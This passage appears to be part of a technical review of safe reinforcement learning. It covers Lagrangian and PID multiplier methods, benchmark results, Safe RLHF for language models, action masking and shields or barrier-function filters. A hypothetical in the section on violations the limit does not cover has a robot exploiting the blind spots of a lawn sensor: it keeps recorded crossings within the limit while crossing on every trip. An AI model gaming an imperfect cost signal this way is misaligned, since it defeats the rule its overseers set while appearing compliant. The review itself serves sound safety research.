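The plain multiplier update adds up every past excess, so λ stays high for some time after the robot has returned to the road. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering and borrowed the usual remedy. Their rule has three terms:

λ = max(0, K_I × accumulated excess + K_P × current excess + K_D × latest rise in cost)

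The designers choose the three K values, and setting K_P and K_D to 0 gives the plain method. The K_P term makes the penalty depend on how often the robot currently crosses. A robot that crosses on 20% of trips faces a higher penalty than one that crosses on 5%, which steers both towards 10%. The K_D term raises the penalty while the crossing rate is rising, even before it reaches the limit.

In a task where a four-legged robot had to press buttons, the K_P term damped the swings at limits from 50 to 200. A much larger K_I also removed them, but the robot then collected less reward because the penalty kept jumping between extremes.

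Later results are mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between this method and a plain multiplier on its own tasks, even after considerable tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) introduces a more general controller that includes both methods as special cases and reduces the swings further. But *SGPC* (November 2026) still describes swings around the limit as common in multiplier methods. Its own method mostly keeps the cost below the limit once training has converged.

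Developers also have to tune these methods carefully. In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), raising the policy's learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.0003 cut a multiplier method's return to about zero on a simple navigation task. Developers who use a multiplier don't have to guess the penalty, but they still have to choose the settings that control how the multiplier changes.

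### Results on shared benchmarks

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of tests in which three simulated robots must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Ray and colleagues allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, and compared CPO with Lagrange-multiplier versions of two standard training algorithms, PPO and TRPO.

CPO did badly, although Achiam was an author of both papers. Averaged over 18 tasks, its excess above the limit was 59% of that of an agent trained with no limit, compared with 1.8% for TRPO with a multiplier. The likely cause was CPO's approximations, which seem to matter more on harder tasks. However, TRPO with a multiplier earned only 33% of the reward of the agent trained with no limit, compared with CPO's 78%, and on the Doggo tasks it earned only 5%. The researchers tuned each method by hand and used three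 random seeds, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the gap.

A limit of 25 is easier to meet than a ban. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) sets the limit to zero on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym, and counts the episodes with no violations. The table gives results for six of the paper's eleven methods on one of the harder tasks, in which a simple robot moves between goals in a crowded arena.

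| Method | Episodes without a violation | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| CUP | 15% | 7.2 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 47% | 2.8 |
| SB-TRPO (the new method) | 68% | 2.4 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 79% | 0.11 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.5 |
| C-TRPO (related to CPO) | 88% | −2.5 |

None of the eleven methods kept more than 88% of episodes free of violations on this task, and the two safest failed at the job, ending with negative returns. SB-TRPO did much better on easier tasks, avoiding violations in 99% of episodes in one driving task and close to 100% in a task with a speed limit.

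Wagner and colleagues explain why a zero limit causes trouble for both older approaches. With d = 0, the multiplier update can only add to λ, so the penalty never comes down and the result depends heavily on its starting value. CPO's fourth step ignores the reward whenever the policy is over the limit. If the robot has to drive beside the lawn and sometimes turns on to the grass by mistake, it could learn to steer better, but staying at the depot also reduces crossings and may do so faster. SB-TRPO requires only part of the possible reduction in cost at each step, which leaves room for the robot to learn to steer better.

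Relaxing the limit wasn't a good solution either. When the researchers allowed the older methods an average cost of 15, the agents used up the allowance on the easier tasks and became much less safe, without substantially higher returns. On the harder tasks, their returns were modestly higher, but they were clearly less safe. At the usual limit of 25, *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that two older methods, PCPO and IPO, achieved higher returns than its own method but exceeded the limit.

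### Violations committed while learning

These final scores leave out violations during training, which hardly matter in a simulator but matter a great deal for a robot that learns on real streets. In the tests by Ray and colleagues, even the agent trained using TRPO with a multiplier committed about 27% as many violations during training as the agent with no limit.

*CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, measures how far the average cost exceeds the limit during training. P3O, a method related to CPO, learned faster than both multiplier methods on five of eight tasks but had the largest overshoot on seven. When it trained a simulated humanoid to keep to a speed limit, the typical cost during training was more than twice the cost limit.

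One way to avoid this is to start with a policy that is already cautious. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) trains such a policy on existing data and uses it to guide exploration. The agent then stays within the limit throughout learning while its performance improves. The method requires suitable data to start from.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought constrained training to language models. In ordinary RLHF, people judge which of two answers is better, which is difficult when someone asks how to commit a crime and the more complete answer is also the more dangerous one. For this paper, crowdworkers ranked the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and marked an answer as safe only if it raised no concern in any of 14 categories. Workers agreed more often this way, on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements,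 compared with 62% for a single overall preference.

Two further models learned from these judgements. A *reward model* scores an answer's helpfulness. A *cost model* scores its harmfulness, with positive numbers for harmful answers and negative numbers for harmless ones. The researchers first wrote the rule as a requirement on every answer: C(y, x) ≤ 0 for any answer y to any prompt x. Reinforcement learning couldn't easily guarantee that, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

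maximise E[R(y, x)] subject to E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0

R and C are the two models' scores, and E is the average over training prompts and the model's answers. In this version, a larger d makes the limit stricter. During training, a multiplier adjusts the weight on harm, as it adjusted the robot's penalty.

Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful answers to 53.08% of their test prompts. The final model, Beaver-v3, gave harmful answers to 2.45%, and human judges also found it more helpful. Not all of this improvement came from the constraint, because each round also used new human judgements, and from the second round the researchers added prompts designed to provoke bad answers. Their comparison of the method with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100, is a better test of the constraint. Very low and very high weights improved either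 helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still not as well as the adjustable multiplier, as judged by GPT-4.

A limit on average cost can allow a language model to give very harmful answers, because its harmless answers can have negative costs that offset the positive ones. The robot's costs are never negative. A lawn crossing has a cost of 1 and a road trip has a cost of 0, so an average of 0.1 means that one trip in ten crosses the lawn. But suppose a language model gives nine harmless answers with a cost of −1 each and one very harmful answer with a cost of +8. The average is −0.1, which satisfies the limit when d = 0. If the harmless answers had even lower costs, the harmful one could be worse and the average would still satisfy the limit. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024)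 calls this problem "safety compensation".

Most successors to Safe RLHF change what the limit applies to or how reliably the model meets it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the finished model meets even its average limit, and adds one that holds with a chosen probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

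*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the limit from single answers, which Safe RLHF covered, to conversations of any length, and proves that its training converges. This is a stronger theoretical result than the earlier methods had, but it is of little use for predicting how often a large deployed model gives harmful answers. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did train a language model, though one with only 70 million parameters, and estimated harm with the cost model from the Beaver project. A low average cost is evidence that the optimisation worked, but weaker evidence about harm, because people didn't judge the answers and the training had optimised against the same cost model.

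### Violations the limit does not cover

A limit on the average suits some rules. Wagner and colleagues give the examples of battery use and wear on a robot's parts, where a little more today can be balanced by a little less tomorrow. It is a poor fit for collisions. In one driving task, *Saute RL* reports an average cost of 16.65 for TRPO with a multiplier, but a cost of 51 or more in the worst tenth of episodes. The average alone would not show an operator that such episodes occurred.

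Researchers can also set limits for individual steps or states, though these methods still act only through training. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) applies a separate limit at each step, so that good behaviour at one step cannot offset bad behaviour at another. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to give each state its own Lagrange multiplier, and reports high returns within the safety limits on Safety Gymnasium tasks.

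The average also depends on the mix of situations in training. Suppose one customer in ten has a short cut that saves 12 steps, while the others have one that saves 4. With d = 0.1, the best policy crosses the lawn only for customers in the first group, because those crossings save the most steps. If half of next year's customers belong to that group, the robot will cross on half of its trips, even though it follows the same policy that met the limit in training.

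Errors in the cost signal can do even more damage. The lawn sensor registers 90% of crossings through the middle and none along the hedge, where the robot earns 4. With a limit of 0.1 *recorded* crossings per trip, the robot earns the most, about 4.2 per trip on average, by crossing the middle on one trip in nine and following the hedge on the other eight. The sensor records an average of 0.1 crossings per trip, although the robot drives over the grass every time. Because recorded crossings stay within the limit, the algorithm stops raising the multiplier at about 2.2, well below the 4 needed to make the road worthwhile.

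A learned cost model has the same weakness. The combined cost model that Dai and colleagues used for evaluation correctly classified 85.83% of test answers as safe or unsafe, so it misclassified about one in seven. If those errors follow a pattern, training can produce harmful answers that the model scores as harmless.

Ray and colleagues anticipated the objection that constraints merely replace the problem of writing a good reward with that of writing a good cost. They replied that developers can learn costs from human judgements just as they learn rewards, which Safe RLHF later did. They also expected prohibitions to transfer well between tasks, since "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. This is a good reason to keep the rule separate from the reward, but the cost signal can still be inaccurate, and a limit on average cost still allows individual violations.

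Researchers have also applied the method to robots that act on camera images and spoken or written instructions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that one such system, SafeVLA, reduced safety violations while completing its tasks as well as before, including in some trials with real objects. It adds that constrained training doesn't guarantee safety on any particular run, and that estimation errors can let violations exceed even the limit on their average. Some developers of these methods also recommend run-time enforcement. Wagner and colleagues advise pairing their trained policies with safeguards at deployment, and Dai and colleagues say that a model trained with Safe RLHF should still have checks before and after it answers.

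## Masking forbidden actions during training

Constrained training reduces violations, but the agent still commits some while it learns. An action mask prevents them from the start. Before each choice, a program works out which actions the rule forbids in the current state and sets their probability to zero. The delivery robot then never drives onto the grass during training. Its designers don't have to choose a penalty or a limit, but they do have to know which actions to forbid in every state. In a board game, the list follows from the written rules, and a shield can compute one from a model of the environment.

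The agent never takes a masked action, so it gets no experience of what the action leads to. If somebody later removes the mask, the agent's behaviour depends on whatever else shaped its policy.

### What a policy learns about a masked action

A policy network gives each action a score, called a *logit*, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(logit of a) / (sum of exp(logit) over all actions)

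A mask replaces the logit of every forbidden action with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before the program converts the logits to probabilities. Each forbidden action then has a probability of practically zero, and the remaining probabilities still add up to 1.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) works through an example with four actions whose logits all equal 1. The agent picks a₀ and receives a reward of 1. The training algorithm then changes each logit in proportion to its *gradient*, the direction and size of the change that would make the rewarded choice more likely.

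| Action | Probability, no mask | Gradient, no mask | Probability, a₂ masked | Gradient, a₂ masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ (chosen) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| a₁ | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| a₂ | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

Without the mask, a₂ loses probability like the other actions that the agent didn't choose. The mask overwrites a₂'s logit with a constant, so the original logit doesn't affect the outcome and its gradient is zero. Training therefore doesn't adjust it, and the policy never learns to avoid a₂.

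Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked gradient is still a correct policy gradient, so following it raises the expected return of the network and the mask together. The procedure is not meant to improve the network's choices without the mask.

Suppose the delivery robot reaches a fork between the road and a route across the lawn, and keeps a Q-value for each. A mask blocks the lawn throughout training. The robot learns by driving on the road that it is worth 2, but it never tries the lawn, so that estimate keeps its starting value. If the designers started every estimate at 0, the robot compares 2 with 0 once they lift the mask, and stays on the road. If they set the starting value to 5, perhaps to encourage exploration, the robot drives across the lawn. The robot behaves the same with either starting value while the mask is on, and it learns nothing about the rule in either case.

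A robot that learns logits does not learn to avoid the lawn either. While the lawn is masked, the road has a probability of 1 whatever its logit, so neither logit changes. If the two logits started equal, the robot is equally likely to choose the lawn or the road once the mask is removed.

In a large neural network, training on other states can also change the masked action's logit, because the network uses the same weights for many states. If turning left is useful at most junctions, the network may come to favour turning left at the lawn too, and the mask hides this mistake by blocking the turn.

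### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent had 200 steps to gather resources, and earned one point each time a worker harvested a resource and another each time a worker brought one back to base. Each action combined eight choices, including which square's unit to command. Usually only two squares held a unit the agent could usefully command, so a randomly chosen square was right one time in 8 on the smallest map and one time in 288 on the largest.

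The researchers tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for each invalid action. They also took the agents that had trained with a mask and ran them without it. The table gives average returns over four runs.

| Map | Masked | Best of the four penalties | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 1 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

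The penalties often did teach the rule. On the 10×10 map, agents trained with any penalty above zero almost entirely stopped selecting invalid units, but they also gathered almost nothing. Even on the smallest map, a penalty of 1 produced agents that broke no rules and earned nothing, while a penalty of 0.01 worked as well as the mask.

By contrast, the agents trained with a mask and then run without it had learned to gather resources but not which units they could command. On the largest map, they spent about 150 of their 200 actions on invalid squares. They earned 17.4 with the rest, far more than agents trained with any of the penalties earned there. Huang and Ontañón conclude that a mask-trained agent can behave usefully to some extent without its mask.

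Later work on the same game suggests that even this is too optimistic. Hou, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the same four maps for 1,000,000 steps, twice as long as before. Without the mask, agents trained by the standard method earned a little on the smallest map and nothing on the other three. Agents trained with penalties did somewhat better than in the earlier work, earning more than 30 points on the 10×10 map with a penalty of 0.01, so short training may explain part of the earlier failure of penalties.

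Hou and colleagues also show how to train an agent that can work without the mask. The program still uses the mask to choose actions, but it computes the gradient from the original, unmasked probabilities. In the example with four actions, the gradient for a₂ is then −0.25 instead of 0, so the network learns to avoid it. They prove that this gradient raises the return of the masked policy and, whenever an action turns out better than expected, also lowers the total probability that the network gives to invalid actions. Agents trained this way still earned about 30 after the mask was removed. Another version, which uses the masked agent's experience to optimise the unmasked policy directly, did even better.

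Huang and Ontañón had tried the unmasked gradient, which they called naive because it doesn't set the gradient for invalid actions to zero. In their tests, the policy changed much more sharply between updates and took longer to train on large maps, but it still earned 38.5 or more on every map with the mask on. The standard method's poor results without a mask therefore come partly from how it computes the gradient, which designers can change.

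### How training without a mask suppresses useful actions

A less obvious drawback of training without a mask is that the robot can learn to avoid an action even when it is allowed. Suppose one customer has given the robot permission to cross a lawn, and there is no other way to the door. The robot meets this customer late in training, after every earlier attempt to drive on to grass has brought a penalty. Because the network barely distinguishes one lawn from another, the robot hardly ever tries to cross this one.

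Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, prove that this happens under fairly general conditions. They consider a policy whose logits have the form

logit of a in state s = φ(s) · w_a

where φ(s) is a list of numbers, called features, that describes the state, and w_a is a list of weights for action a. All actions share the same features. Now take an action a that is invalid in every state the agent has visited, but valid in a state s* that it hasn't reached yet. At the start, all n actions have the same probability, 1/n, in s*. The theorem needs two conditions to hold until the agent reaches s*:

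- In every visited state, a has a lower expected return than the best valid action.
- The features of s* overlap with those of the visited states, in the sense that φ(s*) · E[c(s)φ(s)] > 0.

Here E is the average over visited states, and c(s) is the current probability of a multiplied by how much worse a is than the policy's average choice. After T updates, the probability of a in s* satisfies

π(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n

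where K is the sum of η φ(s*) · E[c(s)φ(s)] over the T updates and η is the step size.

The proof follows the effect of one update. Because a did badly in the visited states, the update subtracts a mixture of their features from w_a. The features of s* overlap with that mixture, so the logit of a falls in s* as well. The changes to all the actions' logits add up to zero, so the other logits rise in total. This keeps the softmax denominator at or above its starting value while the numerator shrinks, so a becomes less likely in s*.

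In a game with 43 actions, a starts with a probability of 1/43, or about 0.023. When K reaches 5.5, its probability in s* is below 0.0001, and an agent in s* would need thousands of attempts to choose it once. However, the decay is exponential in K, not in the number of updates. Each update's contribution to K includes the current probability of a, so updates add less to K as the action becomes rarer.

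The theorem doesn't require an explicit penalty. In Craftax, the survival game that most of the evidence comes from, an invalid action has no effect and earns no reward, but it wastes a step that a valid action could have used.

Designers often add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping choices random, but it can be too weak to solve the problem. According to the March 2026 version of the paper, the bonus stops the probability from falling below exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ))), where r_max is the largest reward and β is the size of the bonus. With β = 0.002 and γ = 0.999, as in the largest Craftax runs, and a maximum reward of 1, this floor is e^(−500,000), which is too close to zero to offer any practical protection. The abstract of the August conference version, also by Zabounidis and colleagues, describes the bonus as "reactive rather than preventive", because it gives no direct update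 in states the agent hasn't visited.

A Craftax agent can descend to the next floor of the dungeon only when it stands on a ladder and has killed eight monsters on the current floor. In experiments without a mask, the probability of descending when it was possible fell as predicted, from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and stayed below 0.01 for over 100 million frames. With a mask, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

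But the agents had a billion frames to recover, and they mostly did. With the most elaborate of three network designs, the masked agent finished with a return of 45.6 and the unmasked agent with 43.9. In a simpler version of Craftax, the unmasked agent finished slightly ahead, 19.2 to 18.9. Masking made a larger difference to speed. The masked agent reached a return of 1.0 after 63% of its training and the unmasked agent after 84%, apparently in a separate game of corridors and doors. Suppression would matter more if the developer had a smaller training budget, or if the agent needed an action so rarely that it never relearned it.

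An agent trained without a mask can learn more slowly, but it may learn more about the rule. In *Diagnosing Constraint Awareness for Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning in MEC*, Sayegh, Al Housseini and colleagues trained two agents to assign tasks from moving vehicles to roadside computers with limited capacity. The only difference was that one agent had impossible assignments masked and the other was penalised for attempting them. The masked agent levelled off at a reward of around 280 after about 500,000 steps. The penalised agent needed about 900,000 steps to reach 240–250, and still attempted an impossible assignment about 3% of the time.

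The researchers then estimated how much each input contributed to the agents' decisions. Inputs that determine whether an assignment is possible, such as a computer's free memory, accounted for 59.7% of the total in the penalised agent and 51.9% in the masked one. The penalised agent also lost less performance when capacity fell or demand rose. This fits the theory that a policy trained with a mask doesn't need to learn the rule. However, a gap of eight percentage points across five training runs is modest evidence, and an agent can use an input without obeying the rule.

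### Teaching the network to predict its own mask

Zabounidis and colleagues wanted the fast learning that a mask allows without needing the mask after training. They gave the network a small classifier for each action, trained on the true mask to predict whether that action is valid in the current state. The classifiers share most of the network with the policy, so learning to predict validity also changes the features that the policy uses. At deployment, the program blocks any action whose predicted probability of being valid is 0.5 or less.

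A classifier does no harm by wrongly blocking a potion the agent would never drink, but it can end the agent's progress by wrongly blocking the ladder. The researchers therefore trained the classifiers with each error weighted by how much it would change the agent's choices. With the most elaborate network, the agent earned 43.2 under masks predicted this way, compared with 21.2 under a standard method that ignored the policy.

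The table gives the Craftax returns for all three networks.

| Network | Trained without a mask | Masked, true mask in test | Masked, "predicted mask" in test | Masked with classifiers, true mask in test | Masked with classifiers, predicted mask in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, no memory | 26.9 | 30.4 | −0.9 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | −0.9 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| Hybrid | 43.9 | 45.6 | −0.9 | 48.8 | 43.2 |

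The classifiers let the agent run without the true mask. But 43.2 is no better than the 43.9 of an agent that never had a mask, and in a further test, training with the true mask didn't produce better classifiers than training without it. The results also don't show that the policy internalised the rule, because the network now computes its own mask and the researchers don't report how the policy behaves when nothing blocks its choices.

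There is a good argument for teaching validity separately from reward. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) considers cases in which computing the mask is the slow step, so designers use penalties instead. It points out that whether an action is permissible is fixed, while rewards vary by chance. A penalty adds the two together, and the agent then has to separate them. A classifier trained directly on the true mask avoids this problem.

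Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, propose a simpler method for agents that schedule factory work. They add a term to the training objective that penalises the total probability the network gives to invalid actions:

added loss = λ × (sum of π(a | s) over all invalid actions a)

This penalty directly lowers the probability of invalid actions in every state the agent visits, whereas an ordinary penalty applies only when the agent attempts one. The researchers expect the policy to need its external mask less as a result, but they report no test with the mask removed.

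They also distinguish permanent rules from temporary events. The order in which a product must go through the machines is a permanent rule, and the agent benefits from learning it. A machine breakdown is temporary, so the designers mask the broken machine. By the same reasoning, the delivery robot should learn where the lawns are but rely on a mask for a road that is closed today.

Some methods that researchers call masking are really penalties. *VAM* (2026) trains a language model to play chess and includes the set of allowed moves in the state. If the model chooses a move outside the set, it receives a fixed penalty and the attempt ends. According to the paper, an infinite penalty would make the best policy equivalent to a hard mask. With any finite penalty, the model can break the rule and has to learn not to.

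### Why the results without a mask differ

Huang and Ontañón found that agents trained with a mask kept between 43% and 84% of their return without it, while Zabounidis and colleagues report a complete collapse. The two experiments tested different things. Huang and Ontañón removed the mask in a strategy game and let the agent choose freely. Zabounidis and colleagues scored the collapsed Craftax runs with "predicted masks", although, according to an appendix, these agents had no classifiers to make predictions. They don't explain what supplied the masks instead.

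If the program used untrained classifiers, they would have blocked actions more or less at random, which could easily be worse than blocking none. The scores are consistent with this. All three networks scored −0.9, with almost no variation between runs. Craftax deducts 0.1 for each health point lost, so an agent that loses nine health points and achieves nothing scores −0.9. But a free policy that kept repeating useless actions might score the same, so we can't tell from the score whether the classifiers were untrained. The score is therefore not a safe measure of what a mask-trained policy does by itself.

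The probabilities inside the network are better evidence. Early in training, the masked agents gave descending a probability of about 0.3 to 0.5 in states where there was no way down. The mask made this harmless, but without it they would have wasted up to half their steps in those states trying to descend. The masked network also hardly distinguished between states where descending was valid and states where it wasn't, since their features remained correlated at about 0.8, compared with about 0.4 for agents with classifiers.

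Other differences would favour the strategy-game agents even if both experiments had simply removed the mask. Huang and Ontañón masked only the unit to command and the target of an attack, two of the eight choices that made up an action. Their agents had to learn the other six from experience, and could still use what they had learned once the mask was gone. Mistakes also did little harm in the strategy game, because the opponent's units stood still and a wasted action used up only one step out of 200. A Craftax agent has to eat, drink and deal with monsters, so wasted steps can kill it.

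None of this explains why Hou and colleagues saw returns fall to zero on the larger maps of the same strategy game. Longer training may have given the masked logits more time to drift, but they didn't test this. Their result is still the clearest evidence that a mask-trained policy can fail completely when the mask is removed.

### Impossible actions and forbidden actions

Nearly all these masks block actions that are impossible, such as commanding a unit that doesn't exist. A mask that keeps the robot off the lawn blocks an action the robot can take and would gain from, so results from one case may not carry over to the other.

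Removing a mask on impossible actions lets the agent waste time but not do anything new. On the largest strategy map, the agent's 150 invalid actions per game only wasted some of its resources. If those actions had been possible but forbidden, the agent would have broken the rule 150 times in 200 steps, and those violations would have mattered more than its return of 17.4.

An agent trained without a mask can learn from experience that impossible actions are useless, which is why the unmasked Craftax agents could do almost as well as the masked ones. But the robot learns to cross the lawn, because crossing earns more reward than taking the road. The suppression theorem requires the invalid action to be worse, so it doesn't apply here. A large enough penalty makes crossing worse, but it may also suppress crossing where it is allowed.

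The Craftax masks do block some moves that are possible but dangerous, such as walking into lava. But lava kills the agent, so an unmasked agent already has a reason to avoid it. These experiments don't include a forbidden action that is possible and earns reward. Counting how often the agent takes such an action after the mask is removed would better test whether masking teaches a rule.

*Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, because it masks actions that are possible but that human experts consider unwise. For example, a factory could produce more than twice the previous period's demand, but a manager may know that most of the extra would go unsold. The masks leave the agent some freedom, for instance by allowing any quantity within a set distance of the expert's recommendation.

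In a car paint shop, where the agent had to reorder cars to reduce colour changes, training with masks based on rules of thumb produced considerably better policies than training without them. In a second problem, the agent had to reduce peak electricity demand by switching off equipment, which it could do only a limited number of times. It never learned to do this well without a mask. An untrained agent choosing at random presumably uses up its few chances before it can learn when they matter.

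Stappert and colleagues also warn that a mask can make the agent worse if the expert is wrong. The agent can't discover a better action that the mask forbids, however long it trains. If the action is only penalized, the agent can still try it and may find that the benefit outweighs the penalty. That is an advantage when the rule is a rule of thumb about stock levels, but it is a reason to use a mask when the designers want the agent to keep the rule even if breaking it would earn more reward.

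## Adding the rule only after training

Developers can mask a forbidden action during training only if they know the rule by then, and often they don't. They may have bought a finished agent, or a customer may put a lawn off limits a year after the delivery robot started work. They can retrain the agent, or leave its policy unchanged and put a shield or filter between the agent and its environment. Adding a shield or filter is quicker, but the policy still follows plans it learned when the forbidden action was available.

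### How a shield works out what to block

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build a shield from a rule and a rough model of the environment. In one example, an agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

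The designers first write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. G means "always" and X means "one second later":

G(level > 0)

G(level < 100)

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

The third line means that if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for the following two seconds. The fourth line applies the same rule to opening. A program turns these lines into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks the history the rule depends on, such as how long ago the valve moved.

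The designers also model the tank roughly. An open valve adds between 1 and 2 litres a second, and users draw off between 0 and 1. The model leaves out energy use, which is irrelevant to the rule.

The program then treats the problem as a game between the agent and an adversarial environment. As *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains, it works backwards. It first marks every state that breaks the rule as dangerous. It then adds every state from which the environment could force the agent into a dangerous one, and repeats this second step until it finds no more.

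For example, if the valve has to stay open for one more second, 98 litres is a dangerous level, because another 2 litres would fill the tank. With two seconds left the dangerous level is 96 litres, and with three it is 94. The shield therefore stops the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, although an overflow would be three seconds away. The states that remain after all the dangerous ones are removed are called the *winning region*, and the shield permits only actions that keep the tank inside it. The full game for the tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

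A shield that replaces unsafe actions after the agent chooses suits an already trained agent better than one that lists the safe actions beforehand, because the agent's policy runs unchanged. If the agent ranks its actions, the shield can substitute the highest-ranked safe one. Otherwise it substitutes an arbitrary safe action, which may be a poor choice.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. But if the real pipe can deliver 3 litres a second, which the model rules out, opening the valve at 93 litres may flood the room.

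Planning for the worst case can also be too strict, because a drone that must allow for every possible gust may have no safe route. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a probabilistic version, which permits an action if the agent could still keep the risk of a violation below a threshold over a set number of steps. But the shield applies the threshold separately at each decision. Suppose the threshold is 10% and a short cut between two buildings carries an 8% risk of a crash. The shield permits the short cut because the drone could fly without further risk afterwards, and it permits the next one for the same reason. A drone that takes four such short cuts has a 28% chance of crashing.

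### Moving an action to the nearest safe one

A valve has two positions, but a robot's speed can take any value, so a filter for speeds usually changes the proposed action by as little as possible. Many such filters use a *control barrier function*. This is a function h(x) that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter allows h to fall, but only slowly when it is close to zero:

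rate of change of h ≥ −αh(x)

The designers choose α, a positive number that sets how fast the agent may approach the boundary. Suppose the delivery robot drives straight at the lawn and h is its distance from the grass in metres. Its speed towards the grass is then the rate at which h falls, so the speed can be at most αh. With α = 0.5 and a policy that always proposes 2 metres per second, the filter gives these results:

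| Distance from the grass | Highest permitted speed | Speed after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 3 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 4 m | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 2 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.25 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, give a formula for the general case. For a robot that sets its own velocity directly, let k be the proposed velocity and ∇h the direction in which h increases fastest. The filter computes

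η = ∇h · k + αh

If η is zero or more, the proposal is safe and the filter does not change it. Otherwise the robot moves at k − η∇h / ‖∇h‖², the velocity closest to k that meets the condition. Suppose the robot is 2 metres from the grass and the proposed velocity is 2 metres per second towards the grass and 1 metre per second sideways. Then η = −2 + 0.5 × 2 = −1, and the filter reduces the speed towards the grass to 1 metre per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

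So a robot that approaches at an angle slides along the edge of the lawn and may get round it. A robot that drives straight at the lawn has no sideways speed to keep, so it slows down and stops at the edge. It stays there safely but doesn't deliver the parcel.

Chen and colleagues found this behaviour in simulation. They started with a controller that would reach its goal from anywhere in an empty space, then added a round obstacle and a filter. From some starting points, the system settled at the edge of the obstacle and never reached the goal. A space with several obstacles had three such sticking points. Adjusting the controller and filter together either removed them or made them unstable, so that a slight push would free the system.

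Filters have also worked on real robots whose policies had already finished training. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, added one to a walking humanoid. Without the filter, the robot broke its joint and motor limits 10.04 times a second, even though its training had discouraged some of these violations. The filter cut the rate to 0.80. Nearly all of the improvement came from motor torque violations, which fell from 8.97 a second to none. Violations of the joint speed limits fell only from 1.05 to 0.80, and a second version of the filter raised them to 1.32.

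In simulation, both versions eliminated violations. The difference is probably due to the model of the robot. The manufacturer's description got the mass wrong by more than 8 kg, and the researchers could only partly correct it.

The same filter caused no measurable loss of performance on a robot arm in normal conditions, but the arm's usual movements already stayed within its limits, so the filter had little to change. We can't tell from this result what happens when an agent's whole plan depends on breaking the rule.

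A further test on the simulated humanoid showed that a filter can keep a robot within its limits without keeping it upright. When the researchers told the robot to walk very fast, most unfiltered runs ended because a joint exceeded its limit. The filtered robot never broke a limit, but it fell over after about three seconds. On uneven ground, the filter sometimes found no action that met all the limits at once. The researchers then had to choose between damping the robot's movements and letting the original policy take over again.

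### What the robot loses

The delivery robot learned to cross the lawn in 4 steps, for a return of 6. Suppose its designers now add a shield. The robot walks 2 steps to the edge of the grass, where the shield blocks it. If it can work out a new route, it walks 2 steps back and takes the 8-step road, for a total of 12 steps and a return of 10 − 12 = −2.

The rule alone lowers the best possible return from 6 to 2, so adding it late costs another 4 points.

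Stopping the robot at the depot would have been more helpful, but the shield blocks only the actions it has to and has no information about where the robot is going.

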